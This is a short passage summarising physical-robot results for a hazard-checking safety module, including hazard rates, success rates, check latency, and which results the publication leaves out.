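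On physical robots, the module cut the hazard rate from 82.4% to 19.5% across three policies. Their combined success rate in safe scenes barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.3%, although RDT's fell from 55.7% to 50.0%. The module worked least well when something stood between the arm and its target, and the robots still had collisions in 35% to 50% of those trials.

Each check took about 0.16 seconds in simulation. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 8 cm in that time, so it may have to slow down or wait before an action it can't undo.

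The published results don't include success rates in the hazardous scenes, so readers can't tell whether the robot finished the task safely or just stopped. They also don't include results for the module in the control scenes. A tester would need both. In the desk scene, she would check whether the robot moves the heavy object first and then finishes clearing up, and whether the module lets it work normally when the heavy object is harmlessly off to one side.
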